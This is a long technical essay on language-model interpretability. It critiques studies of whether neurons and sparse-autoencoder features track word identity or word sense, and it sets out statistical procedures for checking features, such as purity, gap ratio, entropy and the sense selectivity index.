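Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the model does more than pass along the word identity in its token embeddings. They cite a higher ratio in the MLP neurons than in the embeddings, but their tables show this only at layer 0 of GPT-style models. In GPT-2, the excess at layer 0 is 0.02, and by layer 1 the ratio has fallen to 0.63, below the embedding value of 0.71. GPT-2 Medium also drops below its embedding value at layer 1, while BERT and ELECTRA are below theirs already at layer 0.

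The result also depends on which ratio they use. A token embedding is the same for every sense of a word, so polysemy pairs should be about as similar as same-sense pairs, apart from differences in inflection or capitalization. The synonym-free ratio would be about 1 for the embeddings, and a layer could have a higher ratio only if a word's activations were more alike across senses than within one sense. The original ratio gives a lower baseline because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words.

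The figures fit a simpler explanation, in which the model starts with a strong signal for the word and gradually adds information about its sense. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because someone counting concepts may still call a neuron polysemantic if it fires on both senses of "plant" because of the token embedding. A better way to test what training contributes would be to run the same four groups of pairs through a network with randomized weights, as Heap and colleagues did to study label scores.

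### The 57% figure

Ait Hou and Hwa next looked at neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. About 57% of the input pairs that activated these neurons shared a word form. They explicitly say that this is not a general inflation rate, so we can't conclude that 57% of polysemanticity is really polysemy.

Every input in the calculation contained one of the selected polysemous words, and the dataset had many sentences for each. In ordinary text, two passages that activate a neuron might share no important word. Ait Hou and Hwa note that over 80% of frequent English words are polysemous, but we can't infer from this how often a neuron's activating passages share a word, or whether they use it in different senses.

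Ait Hou and Hwa don't say which sentence pairs they used to calculate the 57% figure, so we can't infer much from it about how much flagged neurons depend on words. About 81,400 of the dataset's roughly 134,600 pairs, or 60%, share a word by design. If they used the whole dataset, flagged neurons would be no more likely to fire on pairs that share a word than on other pairs. If they used only the polysemy and unrelated pairs, the base rate would be 50%, and 57% would be a modest increase.

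### Removing word identity from the activations

If neurons represent word identity along a few shared directions, researchers could remove those directions before measuring overlap. To find them, Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words with synonyms and computed a difference vector for each:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{w_i} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{syn}_i}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{w_i}$ is the word's average activation vector and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{syn}_i}$ is its synonym's. Subtracting one from the other should cancel most of the shared meaning and leave what is particular to the word. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They call the space formed by the leading directions the lexical identity subspace.

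To remove the first $k$ directions $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_k$, one subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along them:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

The table gives the results, averaged over layers. The gap is the similarity of polysemy pairs minus that of synonym pairs.

| Directions removed | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 $R_{\text{lex}}$ | Pythia-1B gap | Pythia-1B $R_{\text{lex}}$ |
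|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, reduced the gap by about 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. The 37–51% that Ait Hou and Hwa give for this reduction is the fall in $R_{\text{lex}}$. After they removed 50 directions, synonym pairs overlapped more than polysemy pairs.

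Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that word identity is compact, but their method partly guarantees this. Sixty-two difference vectors can span at most 62 directions, about 2% of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer. Removing 50 of them eliminates most of what distinguishes these particular words from their synonyms. If the test used the same words, the gap would probably close whether or not the directions capture word identity in general. A test on new words would be more convincing, but they don't report one.

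How the gap closed is also unclear. Their table lists a small rise in similarity for polysemy pairs and a larger fall for synonym pairs, and their text explains the changes the same way. Those changes would widen the gap, but reversing both signs matches the reported gaps almost exactly, so the signs are probably wrong. If so, removing 20 directions closed the gap mainly by making synonyms more similar, and only slightly reduced the overlap between two senses of one word.

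Finding the subspace this way requires a list of synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried using each word's nearest neighbor among GPT-2's token embeddings instead. The resulting subspace overlapped the original by 0.19–0.25, compared with 0.026 for a random subspace, so using nearest neighbors recovers only part of the original.

### An adjusted polysemanticity score

Their other correction leaves the activations alone and lowers the scores of certain neurons:

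$$P_j^{\text{adj}} = P_j^{\text{raw}} - \hat{\lambda}_\ell F_j, \qquad \hat{\lambda}_\ell = R_{\text{lex}}(\ell)\,\bar{P}_\ell$$

$P_j^{\text{raw}}$ is the original polysemanticity score of neuron $j$, and $\bar{P}_\ell$ is the average score in layer $\ell$. $F_j$ is 1 if the neuron is a form detector and 0 otherwise. A form detector fires at a consistent level in all sentences containing a particular word and responds differently to other words. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa selected the 50 neurons that best met these conditions.

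At layer 6 of GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ is 0.42. If the average score at that layer were 0.60, every form detector's score would fall by about 0.25. A form detector with a score of 0.70 would drop to 0.45 and would no longer count as polysemantic if the cut-off were 0.50.

Finding form detectors requires only word identity, but computing $R_{\text{lex}}$ requires sentences with labelled senses, which limits the correction to datasets such as SemCor. The formula also treats $R_{\text{lex}}$ as the word's share of the overlap. If the effects are additive, that share is about 71% at layer 6, so the deduction is arguably too small.

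The correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons at layer 6 and 10.4% on average across GPT-2's layers. Of the reclassified neurons, 93–94% responded about equally to both senses. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these rates a conservative lower bound, since 50 neurons are only 1.6% of a layer. They conclude that a "substantial portion" of measured polysemanticity is lexical identity, but even as a lower bound, the rates support this much less strongly than the 57% figure might suggest.

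### Two arguments that neurons rarely mix concepts

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the idea that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

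Like Ait Hou and Hwa, Cammarata thinks researchers have attributed too much to superposition, but he proposes a different cause, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Both word form and meaning shaped what this neuron detects, so it is hard to classify as tracking one or the other.

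The 90% estimate isn't based on a test of word senses. A neuron that fires on every "plant" could be described as detecting one thing, the word, or two things, greenery and factories. The estimate depends on which description the person or model doing the counting prefers.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, studies a different Qwen model and groups each neuron's activity by its role in the model's computation. Most neurons had only one role or one that was far more important than the rest. A judge given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternatives were random text. As with the invented "bank" feature, this test is too easy to show whether a neuron tracks a word or one of its meanings. The paper's two case studies of how circuits disambiguate meanings are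 more relevant, but two cases can't show how common it is for neurons to respond to a word regardless of its meaning.

The main published reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, with the count rising from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. This is relevant to how many neurons someone would have to read to explain a prediction, but not to whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

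Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That figure doesn't test word senses either, but one of their examples comes close. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the name, so someone looking only at the inputs could call the neuron polysemantic, even though it contributes the same token to the output in both cases.

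A low rate of mixed outputs can coexist with the overlap that Ait Hou and Hwa measured. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If a neuron fires on "plant" in both senses, it adds that vector in both contexts. The vector may well stand for one thing, but the neuron would still increase the similarity of polysemy pairs.

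These arguments also don't remove the need to deal with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, overlap between MLP neurons isn't good evidence of superposition, but SAEs trained on the residual stream still have compressed features to separate.

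## Checking whether a feature's top examples share a word form

Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a feature's top-activating examples share a word form and, if they do, testing whether the feature separates that word's senses. They give no procedure for the first check. Reading twenty snippets may not be enough, because the result can depend on how the reader treats word pieces, capital letters and plurals.

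### Collecting and grouping the words

A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect about 20 examples from the top of the feature's activation range and 20 from each of several lower ranges, leaving out duplicates.
2. In each example, mark the peak token, which is the token on which the feature fires most strongly.
3. Rebuild the whole word that contains the peak token.
4. Ignore capitalization and leading spaces.
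5. Decide whether to group inflections such as "banks" with the base form, and record the decision.
6. Compute the measures described below, separately for each range.
7. Read the examples that don't contain the most common word.

The check needs examples from lower activation ranges because a word-form feature fires on one form and little else, and the top examples don't show what else a feature fires on. Suppose the top 20 examples all peak on "bank", but weaker activations fall on "lender", "mortgage" and "savings". The feature probably tracks finance, with "bank" as its strongest trigger. If "bank" dominates every range, the feature is much more likely to track the word form.

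Without step 3, a peak on "Car", the first piece of "Carole", would wrongly count as the word "car" after case-folding. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, avoid this error by matching tokens to words by character position. When they need one activation vector for a word, they use its first piece, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa use its last. In a GPT-style model, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word. The check uses whichever piece has the peak, but that piece's position in the word is worth recording.

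Either a lemmatizer or a stemmer can group inflections. A lemmatizer groups words by lemma, so it puts "went" with "go". A stemmer cuts off word endings, so it can group words with unrelated meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a GPT-2 feature that fires on "parks", "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". A stemmer would put "parking" with "parks", though a parking space has little to do with a public park. It would leave out "Recreation", which probably appears because of the phrase "Parks and Recreation".

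### Purity, gap ratio and entropy

Let $w_i$ be the word form at the peak of example $i$, $a_i$ the activation there, and $k$ the number of examples. Lexical purity is the share of examples that contain the most common form:

$$\text{purity} = \max_w \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[w_i = w]$$

The gap ratio compares the two highest activations, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

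Cho and colleagues use both. A third measure adapts Heap and colleagues' token entropy to word forms, with $p_w$ as each form's share of the total activation:

$$p_w = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i = w} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

Suppose a feature has 20 peaks of equal strength. After case-folding, 15 are on "bank", three on "banks", one on "lender" and one on "shore".

| Measure | "bank" and "banks" separate | "bank" and "banks" grouped |
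|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Token entropy | 1.15 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Gap ratio | 0 | 0 |

With grouping, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.57 bits. The maximum for 20 examples is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, which would require the feature to fire equally strongly on 20 different words. If the feature fired half as strongly on "lender" and "shore" as on the other examples, the entropy would fall to 0.35 bits, while purity would stay at 0.90 because it doesn't depend on strength.

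Entropy also distinguishes features with the same purity. If half the peaks are on "bank" and half on "lender", purity is 0.5 and entropy is 1 bit, which suggests a small group of related words. If half are on "bank" and the rest are spread evenly over ten different words, purity is still 0.5 but entropy is about 2.7 bits, which suggests one word plus assorted other triggers.

Reading the leftover words can also help identify which meanings the feature responds to. In the invented example, "lender" is close to the financial sense of "bank" and "shore" to the river sense, so the feature may respond to both, though two examples are far too few to establish this.

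### A search for single-token features

Cho and colleagues call a feature single-token if it responds to one vocabulary item and its variants. They searched for such features among 3.9 million from six models, using the top 20 activations that Neuronpedia stores for each feature. To qualify, a feature needed a purity of at least 0.6, a gap ratio of at least 0.3, and a top token that begins with a space, which usually marks the start of a word in GPT-2's vocabulary.

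In the SAEs for GPT-2, 364 features qualified. Of these, 331 were in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1, and no later layer had more than four. Finding most of them early makes sense because the model has had little chance by then to combine a word with its context. The 364 features are 0.12% of all the features searched, and the 331 are 1.35% of layer 0. Cho and colleagues give the overall share as 1.48%, but they divide the count from all twelve layers by the size of one layer's dictionary.

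The count depends heavily on the criteria. Without the requirement for a leading space, 4,227 features qualified instead of 364. Most of the difference probably comes from features that peak on fragments of words. The source of the examples also matters: when Cho and colleagues exported the top ten activations again, only 164 features met the same criteria, though they warn that the two counts aren't directly comparable.

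A more serious problem is that the gap ratio apparently compares separate occurrences, even of the same word. Cho and colleagues describe it as showing how sharply the top token dominates, which suggests a comparison between the top word and its nearest rival. But one of their example features, for "follow", has a purity of 1.00 and a gap ratio of 0.40. If every slot contains a form of "follow", the two strongest activations must both be on that word.

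A feature that fires on every "bank" with almost the same strength would then have a gap ratio near zero. If its two strongest activations were 10.0 and 9.8, the ratio would be 0.02, and the feature would fail the 0.3 threshold despite perfect purity. The search may therefore miss the steadiest word detectors and favor features with one unusually strong example. Consistent with this, the activation of the features it found fell on average to about 30% of its maximum by the tenth slot, compared with 65% for other features.

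Cho and colleagues call their gap ratio threshold of 0.3 conservative because it is well below 0.77, the 99th percentile for randomly generated activations. But this suggests the threshold is lenient, because chance alone would produce gap ratios above 0.3 in more than 1% of cases.

A better version would average the activations for each word form, then compare the two highest averages. If "bank" averaged 10 and "lender" averaged 5, the gap would be 0.5, no matter how evenly the feature fired on "bank".

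The reported entropy figures also need care because they seem to measure how evenly activation spreads over the example slots, whatever words those slots contain. The averages are almost the same, at 2.23 for single-token features and 2.28 for the rest. But single-token features have 92% of their activation on the top token, so their entropy over words would be far lower than 2.23.

The Neuronpedia label included the top token for 64% of single-token features, compared with 8% of other features. The labels for the remaining 36% of single-token features left out the word that best predicted where the feature fired.

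### Testing tokens one at a time

Another check doesn't require a text corpus. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) feed the model each token in the vocabulary separately, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. This gives a list of the tokens that activate each feature on their own.

In layer 8 of GPT-2, 76% of the features in a public SAE fired on at least one isolated token. For 39% of these features, the isolated token that activated the feature most strongly matched what activated it in ordinary text. For 66%, at least one of the isolated tokens that activated the feature matched. Cho and colleagues, using SAEs from the same series, found only one single-token feature in that layer.

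The two results are compatible because a feature that fires on isolated tokens can still fire on several different words. A finance feature, for example, might respond to "bank", "mortgage" and "lender" when each appears alone. The list of tokens therefore needs to be grouped in the same way as the corpus examples. If the list contains only "bank", "Bank" and "banks", the feature is a good candidate for a word-form feature.

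Even then, the test can't show whether the feature distinguishes senses. Without context, the model may represent "bank" in its most common sense, so a feature for financial banks could fire as strongly as one for the word form. The test also misses words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. It may give false positives for features that respond to position, because every test token comes right after the start marker. Bondielli and colleagues found such features in a Llama model. When they put another word at the start of a sentence, the activations moved to that word.

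A longer post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, describes a variant that measures how much context it takes to activate a feature. It runs the model on only the last token of a passage that activates the feature, then on the last two, and so on, until the activation reaches 90% of its maximum. If "bank" alone is enough, the earlier words add little, but a feature that reaches 90% only with "opened an account at the bank" depends on more than the word form.

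Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features in medium-sized SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They think this happens partly because common tokens appear in an SAE's training data far more often than any particular longer context, and partly because the activation vector for a token sequence stays similar to the vector for its last token alone, even in deep layers.

To reduce the number of such features, they added a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction, so its features no longer have to supply that part. Fewer than 5% of the resulting SAEs' features fired strongly on any isolated token, and the SAEs needed about 25% fewer active features to reconstruct equally well. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use many of their features to record which word is present.

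### Comparing decoder directions with token embeddings

One can also check a feature without any examples by computing the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every token embedding, then looking at the closest tokens. If the feature adds a word's identity to the reconstruction, its direction should resemble that word's token embedding.

The single-token features that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 had an average similarity of 0.67 to their top token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other features. The logit lens ranked the top token first for 89% of the single-token features and 12% of the others. These two results are not independent evidence, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores.

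To use this comparison as a detector, Cho and colleagues compute a gap ratio from a feature's similarities to its two closest embeddings. They flag the feature if its highest similarity is above 0.2 and its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer.

Variants of a word also distort this version of the ratio. According to the longer post on tokenized SAEs, closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have a similarity of 0.5–0.8 in GPT-2, and most single-token features learn both. Suppose a decoder direction has a similarity of 0.60 to "cat" and 0.55 to "Cat". The relative gap is only 0.08, even though the feature may be an excellent detector of the word. Grouping variants before computing the gap would avoid this.

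The decoder direction is also only indirect evidence of when a feature fires, because firing depends on the encoder. Cho and colleagues tested 2,872 features selected this way in Llama-3.1-8B on about 520,000 tokens of text, and every feature fired on its expected token at least once. This shows that the expected token can activate each feature, but not whether many other tokens also do.

A labelling model can describe the same trigger in different ways. Cho and colleagues matched two features from different SAEs to the token "operatorname", a command for typesetting formulas. Neuronpedia labels one "mathematical operators and functions" and the other "the string operatorname". Only the second label would lead a reader to suspect a word-form feature.

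In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a label from the decoder direction alone. One feature's peak token was always "forever". Neuronpedia labeled it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labeled it "forever". Meng and colleagues selected this case to show how the two methods can differ, so it doesn't show how often the new labels are better. They also trained the model on Neuronpedia labels, so it may have learned some of the same labeling patterns.

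### Differences between SAE families

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope (SAEs for Google's Gemma models) as in Llama Scope (SAEs for Llama). *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, apparently an earlier version of the study, gives this ratio for layer 0 only.

The gap ratio probably explains much of the difference. It reached only 0.17 in Llama Scope, compared with 0.76 in Gemma Scope, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude Llama Scope features almost regardless of purity. Cho and colleagues attribute the low values to converting these SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU, which changed their activations. When they used decoder directions instead, they found 3,759 features in Gemma-2-9B (0.55% of the total) and 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%), and the difference shrank from 46-fold to about twofold.

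Even the twofold difference is uncertain, because the decoder test can't select more than about 1% of the features in any layer. It selected 0.92–0.99% of features in several SAE designs that Cho and colleagues tested on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the choice of activation function makes little difference there, but most of those SAEs were close to the test's maximum.

The same limit affects the comparison of layers. Cho and colleagues report that single-token features cluster in layer 0 in GPT-2 but are spread across many layers in Gemma-2-2B. However, the GPT-2 counts come from activations and the Gemma counts from decoder directions. A test that selects up to 1% of every layer tends to spread its results across layers, so the contrast may be due more to the different tests than to differences between the models.

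### Word families and parts of speech

Asking people to classify features is a simpler way to estimate how common these features are. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an SAE on activations from several layers of a small Llama model. They had human annotators and GPT-4o classify 100 features by what triggers them. The annotators classified 31% as triggered by a single word or a family of closely related forms, and GPT-4o classified 33% that way. All 100 features had already passed a filter for strong activation, so the share in the whole dictionary may differ.

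Zeng and colleagues also scored each feature's interpretability from 1 to 5 by how consistently its examples fitted a pattern of any kind. A feature that fires only on "act", "acting" and "acted" can therefore get a perfect score.

The boundary between categories was sometimes unclear. Zeng and colleagues list one feature as a semantic concept, "enforcing or imposing rules". Its triggers include "impose", "imposed", "imposes", "imposition" and "enforce", and all three examples they print contain "impose". Four of these five triggers share a stem. The feature may well respond to the idea, but the three examples would fit a word-form feature equally well.

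The estimates from these studies vary enormously:

| What counts as word-bound | SAE | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| High purity, large gap ratio and a complete word | GPT-2, all layers | 0.12% |
| Decoder direction close to one token embedding | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 0.27% |
| Decoder direction close to one token embedding | Gemma-2-9B, all layers | 0.55% |
| Judged from the top examples | Llama-3.2-1B, 100 filtered features | 31–33% |
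| Mainly reconstructs a common token | Medium-sized SAEs, such as one for GPT-2 | 35–45% |

None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many features track form alone, because the lower ones come from narrow tests that probably miss many word-form features, and the higher ones include features that may also respond to a meaning.

Bondielli and colleagues found effects of word form in features associated with grammar. They trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the features of an SAE for Llama-3-8B, and it was 88% accurate. To see how much of this accuracy came from memorizing words, they assigned each word a random part of speech and retrained the classifier, which was then 54% accurate. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

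That conclusion is doubtful because, in the same study, a classifier that used only token embeddings, which contain no information from the sentence, also reached 88%. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the word. The random labels remove that regularity, so they test only memorization and probably understate how useful word identity is.

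Their results for individual categories support this reading. A few features together cover nearly all determiners, but Bondielli and colleagues point out that this could happen with separate features for "the", "a" and other common forms, without any of them representing determiners in general. Features associated with verbs also fired on nouns with the same spelling, as in "to drink" and "the drink". A form check would group these uses of "drink" together, so someone interested in grammar would also need to label each use's part of speech.

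### When the check gives the wrong answer

Rebuilding whole words from tokens can hide a shared fragment. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "gu" at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Its examples all have the same peak token, but grouping them by word gives low purity and high entropy because the words differ. Running the measures on both tokens and words would catch such cases.

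The shared form may also come before the peak. The longer post on tokenized SAEs describes a feature that fires on whatever token follows "in the". The peak words vary, and the pattern is visible only in the preceding words, so it makes sense to repeat the measures for the token just before the peak.

Other languages can cause errors in both directions. In a mostly English corpus, a feature for banks in general may have "bank" in all its top examples even if it would also fire on "banco" or "banque". Translating some examples, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether the feature fires on other languages too. In the other direction, German "die" and English "die" count as one form unless the procedure records the language. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so step 3 needs software that finds word boundaries.

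Repeated text can inflate purity, because twenty copies of one sentence all have the same peak word. Removing exact duplicates isn't always enough. Zeng and colleagues describe a feature for numbers in dates, and two of its three printed examples contain "Blocked Unblock Follow Following", apparently copied from the header of a blogging site. The two examples have different names and dates, so they aren't exact duplicates. Limiting the number of examples from each website would help.

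Dense features fire on so many words that their top examples may share no form. Their low purity could then be mistaken for evidence of a broad concept. Feature #5132 in a GPT-2 SAE, for instance, fired on 47.5% of Ait Hou and Hwa's inputs. Checking the firing rate first would identify such a feature, which needs a separate investigation whatever its purity.

### What a positive result means

High purity in every activation range shows that a word form predicts where the feature fires. If that word is "forever", the feature will rarely fire on an unrelated meaning, because "forever" has one main sense. But it may miss "eternally" and "for all time", which matters to anyone who wants to detect the idea in any wording.

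When a word is ambiguous, a feature's top examples may share both a form and a sense. Zeng and colleagues put a feature for "free" in the word-family category, but the three examples they print are all about free markets. The feature might fire on every "free", including "free samples" and "free from prison", or only on the economic sense. It is similarly unclear whether their "act" feature fires on the theatrical sense, because none of its printed examples is about theatre.

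Collecting random sentences that contain the word can reveal a little more, and it doesn't require labelling senses. Ait Hou and Hwa's method for finding form detectors scores a unit's consistency on such sentences as one minus the ratio of the standard deviation of its activation to the mean. A feature that fires at exactly the same strength on every "bank" therefore has a consistency of 1. The method then multiplies consistency by a measure of how differently the unit responds to other words.

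Consistency also depends on how common each sense is. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on every financial "bank" and not at all on river banks. If the sentences are split evenly between the two senses, its consistency is 0. If 90% are financial, as in much ordinary text, its consistency is 0.67, and it could easily be mistaken for a slightly noisy word detector. A researcher needs enough labeled sentences from the rarer sense to tell whether a feature tracks the word or only one of its senses.

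## Checking whether a feature tells word senses apart

Before collecting those sentences, a researcher has to choose which senses to compare. Unrelated senses, such as the two meanings of "bank", give a clearer result than related ones, such as those of "space".

The researcher then runs the model on sentences labeled by sense, records the feature's activation at the last token of the word, and compares how often and how strongly the feature fires for each sense. This is easy to do, but the result depends heavily on which sentences the researcher chooses and how large a difference between senses they require.

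### Collecting the sentences

Rare senses take the most work to collect. If one in ten uses of "bank" is about a river, finding 70 river sentences means reading about 700 uses, or 3,500 if it is one in fifty. Searching for "bank" near "river" is quicker, but it favors the easiest cases. A feature might separate the senses in those sentences and fail on "they slid down the muddy bank".

The two groups of sentences should also differ only in the word's sense. If the financial sentences come from newspapers and the river sentences from novels, a feature for journalistic prose will seem to distinguish the senses. Using the same inflection of the word and similar sources in both groups reduces this risk.

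It's best to split the sentences into two halves at the start, keeping sentences from the same document together, then pick features and cut-offs on one half and repeat the measurement on the other. The repeat is needed because a feature picked from thousands for separating the senses well in one sample will usually separate them less well in the next.

### The clue has to come before the word

"The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was steep and muddy" begin with the same two words. A GPT-style model computes the same vector at "bank" in both, because it uses only that word and the words before it. With pairs like this, any feature will seem unable to tell the senses apart.

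Sentences with no clue before the word can also hide a real difference between senses. Suppose a feature fires on every "bank" that earlier words mark as financial and on none that they mark as a riverbank. Suppose it also fires on 80% of those with no earlier clue, because the model defaults to the more common financial sense. If half the sentences for each sense have no earlier clue, the feature will fire on 90% of financial banks and 40% of riverbanks. If every sentence had an earlier clue, the rates would be 100% and 0%.

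To avoid this, a researcher can cut each sentence off right after the word, ask a person or another language model which sense the word has, and keep only the sentences that get the right answer. Ait Hou and Hwa don't describe a check like this, so some of the failure to tell senses apart that they found in GPT-style models may come from clues that appear only after the word.

### The sense selectivity index

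To measure the difference between senses, Ait Hou and Hwa use the sense selectivity index (SSI). It is the size of Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the unit's average activations for the two senses, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of activations within one sense. If a feature averages 6 on financial banks and 4 on river banks, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, its index is 1.

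Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. They describe these cut-offs as the standard conventions for large and small effects, but the usual benchmarks are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Their sense-blind group can therefore include neurons with effects just below medium, and their sense-selective group includes only neurons with effects more than two and a half times the benchmark for large.

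The index $d$ can be converted into the probability of correctly matching two random sentences, one for each sense, to their senses by guessing that the sentence with the higher activation has the sense with the higher average. If activations for each sense are normally distributed with equal spread, this probability is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

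| Index | Usual description | Chance of a correct guess | Ait Hou and Hwa's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 56% | Sense-blind |
| 0.5 | Medium | 64% | Upper limit for sense-blind |
| 0.8 | Large | 71% | Neither |
| 2.0 | Far above large | 92% | Lower limit for sense-selective |

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the usual benchmarks arbitrary and recommends explaining an effect's practical consequences instead. For features, that would mean reporting the index itself and the firing rates, especially for the many features whose index is likely to fall between 0.5 and 2. Ait Hou and Hwa found that moving their cut-offs changed the number of neurons in each group but not the overall pattern.

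A feature can also have a high index without being useful for telling the senses apart. If a feature's activation averages 10 on financial banks and 9 on river banks, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its index is 2.5. It counts as sense-selective, but it fires strongly on both senses, so using it to detect finance would also pick up nearly every riverbank.

### Features that are usually zero

The index suits neurons better than SAE features, because an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. If a feature fires at strength 10 on 30% of the financial uses of "bank" and never on the river uses, its firing always indicates the financial sense. But the zeros lower its average and widen the spread, so its index is only 0.93. If it fired on 10% of the financial uses, its index would be 0.47, low enough to count as sense-blind.

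In their SAE analysis, Ait Hou and Hwa count only features that fire on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. This rule excludes both versions of the feature, but a version that fired on slightly more than 30% of the sentences using "bank" in its financial sense would still fall in the middle category.

The conversion to a probability fails here too. An index of 0.93 implies a 74% chance of ranking a random pair correctly, but the actual chance is 65% because 70% of pairs are tied at zero and each tie counts as half correct. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) tested this conversion on simulated data in *Not normal* and found substantial bias when the distributions were skewed or had unequal spread. Too many zeros can make other statistics unreliable as well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of which features work for steering, warns that its measure of how features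 fire together is unreliable because many of the features never fired on its 99 prompts.

Reporting the two firing rates and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is safer. AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. In the example, the rates of 30% and 0% show that the feature fires for only one sense but misses most uses of that sense. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features by Cohen's *d* and then checked the selection with AUC and firing rates. The measures agreed there, but they may not for a feature that rarely fires.

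### How many sentences the test needs

SemCor gave Ait Hou and Hwa between 5 and 15 sentences per sense, with an average of about ten. That is enough to compare averages over hundreds of words, but not to classify one feature on one word. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from their paper, and it assumes normal distributions. With $n$ sentences per sense, the standard error of *d* is approximately

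$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}}$$

With ten sentences per sense, the standard error of *d* is about 0.45, nearly as large as the 0.5 cut-off for sense-blindness. A feature with a true *d* of 0.8, a large effect by the usual benchmarks, would measure below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. A feature with no difference between senses would measure above 0.5 about 28% of the time. With 70 sentences per sense, these error rates fall to about 4% and less than 1%.

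Calling a feature sense-blind means claiming there is no difference between senses, and failing to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence for that. Lakens (2017) explains a better method in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, such as a *d* of 0.5 in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for *d* lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5, the researcher can reject differences at least that large.

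With ten sentences per sense, the interval extends almost 0.8 on each side of the estimate. It can't fit between −0.5 and 0.5 even if the two averages are identical, so no feature could pass. According to Lakens, an 80% chance of passing with limits of ±0.5 requires 70 sentences per sense, assuming the true difference is zero. Limits of ±0.8 require only 28, while limits of ±0.2 require 429. Someone with 30 sentences per sense could therefore reasonably rule out a large difference, but not a medium one.

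### Form detectors

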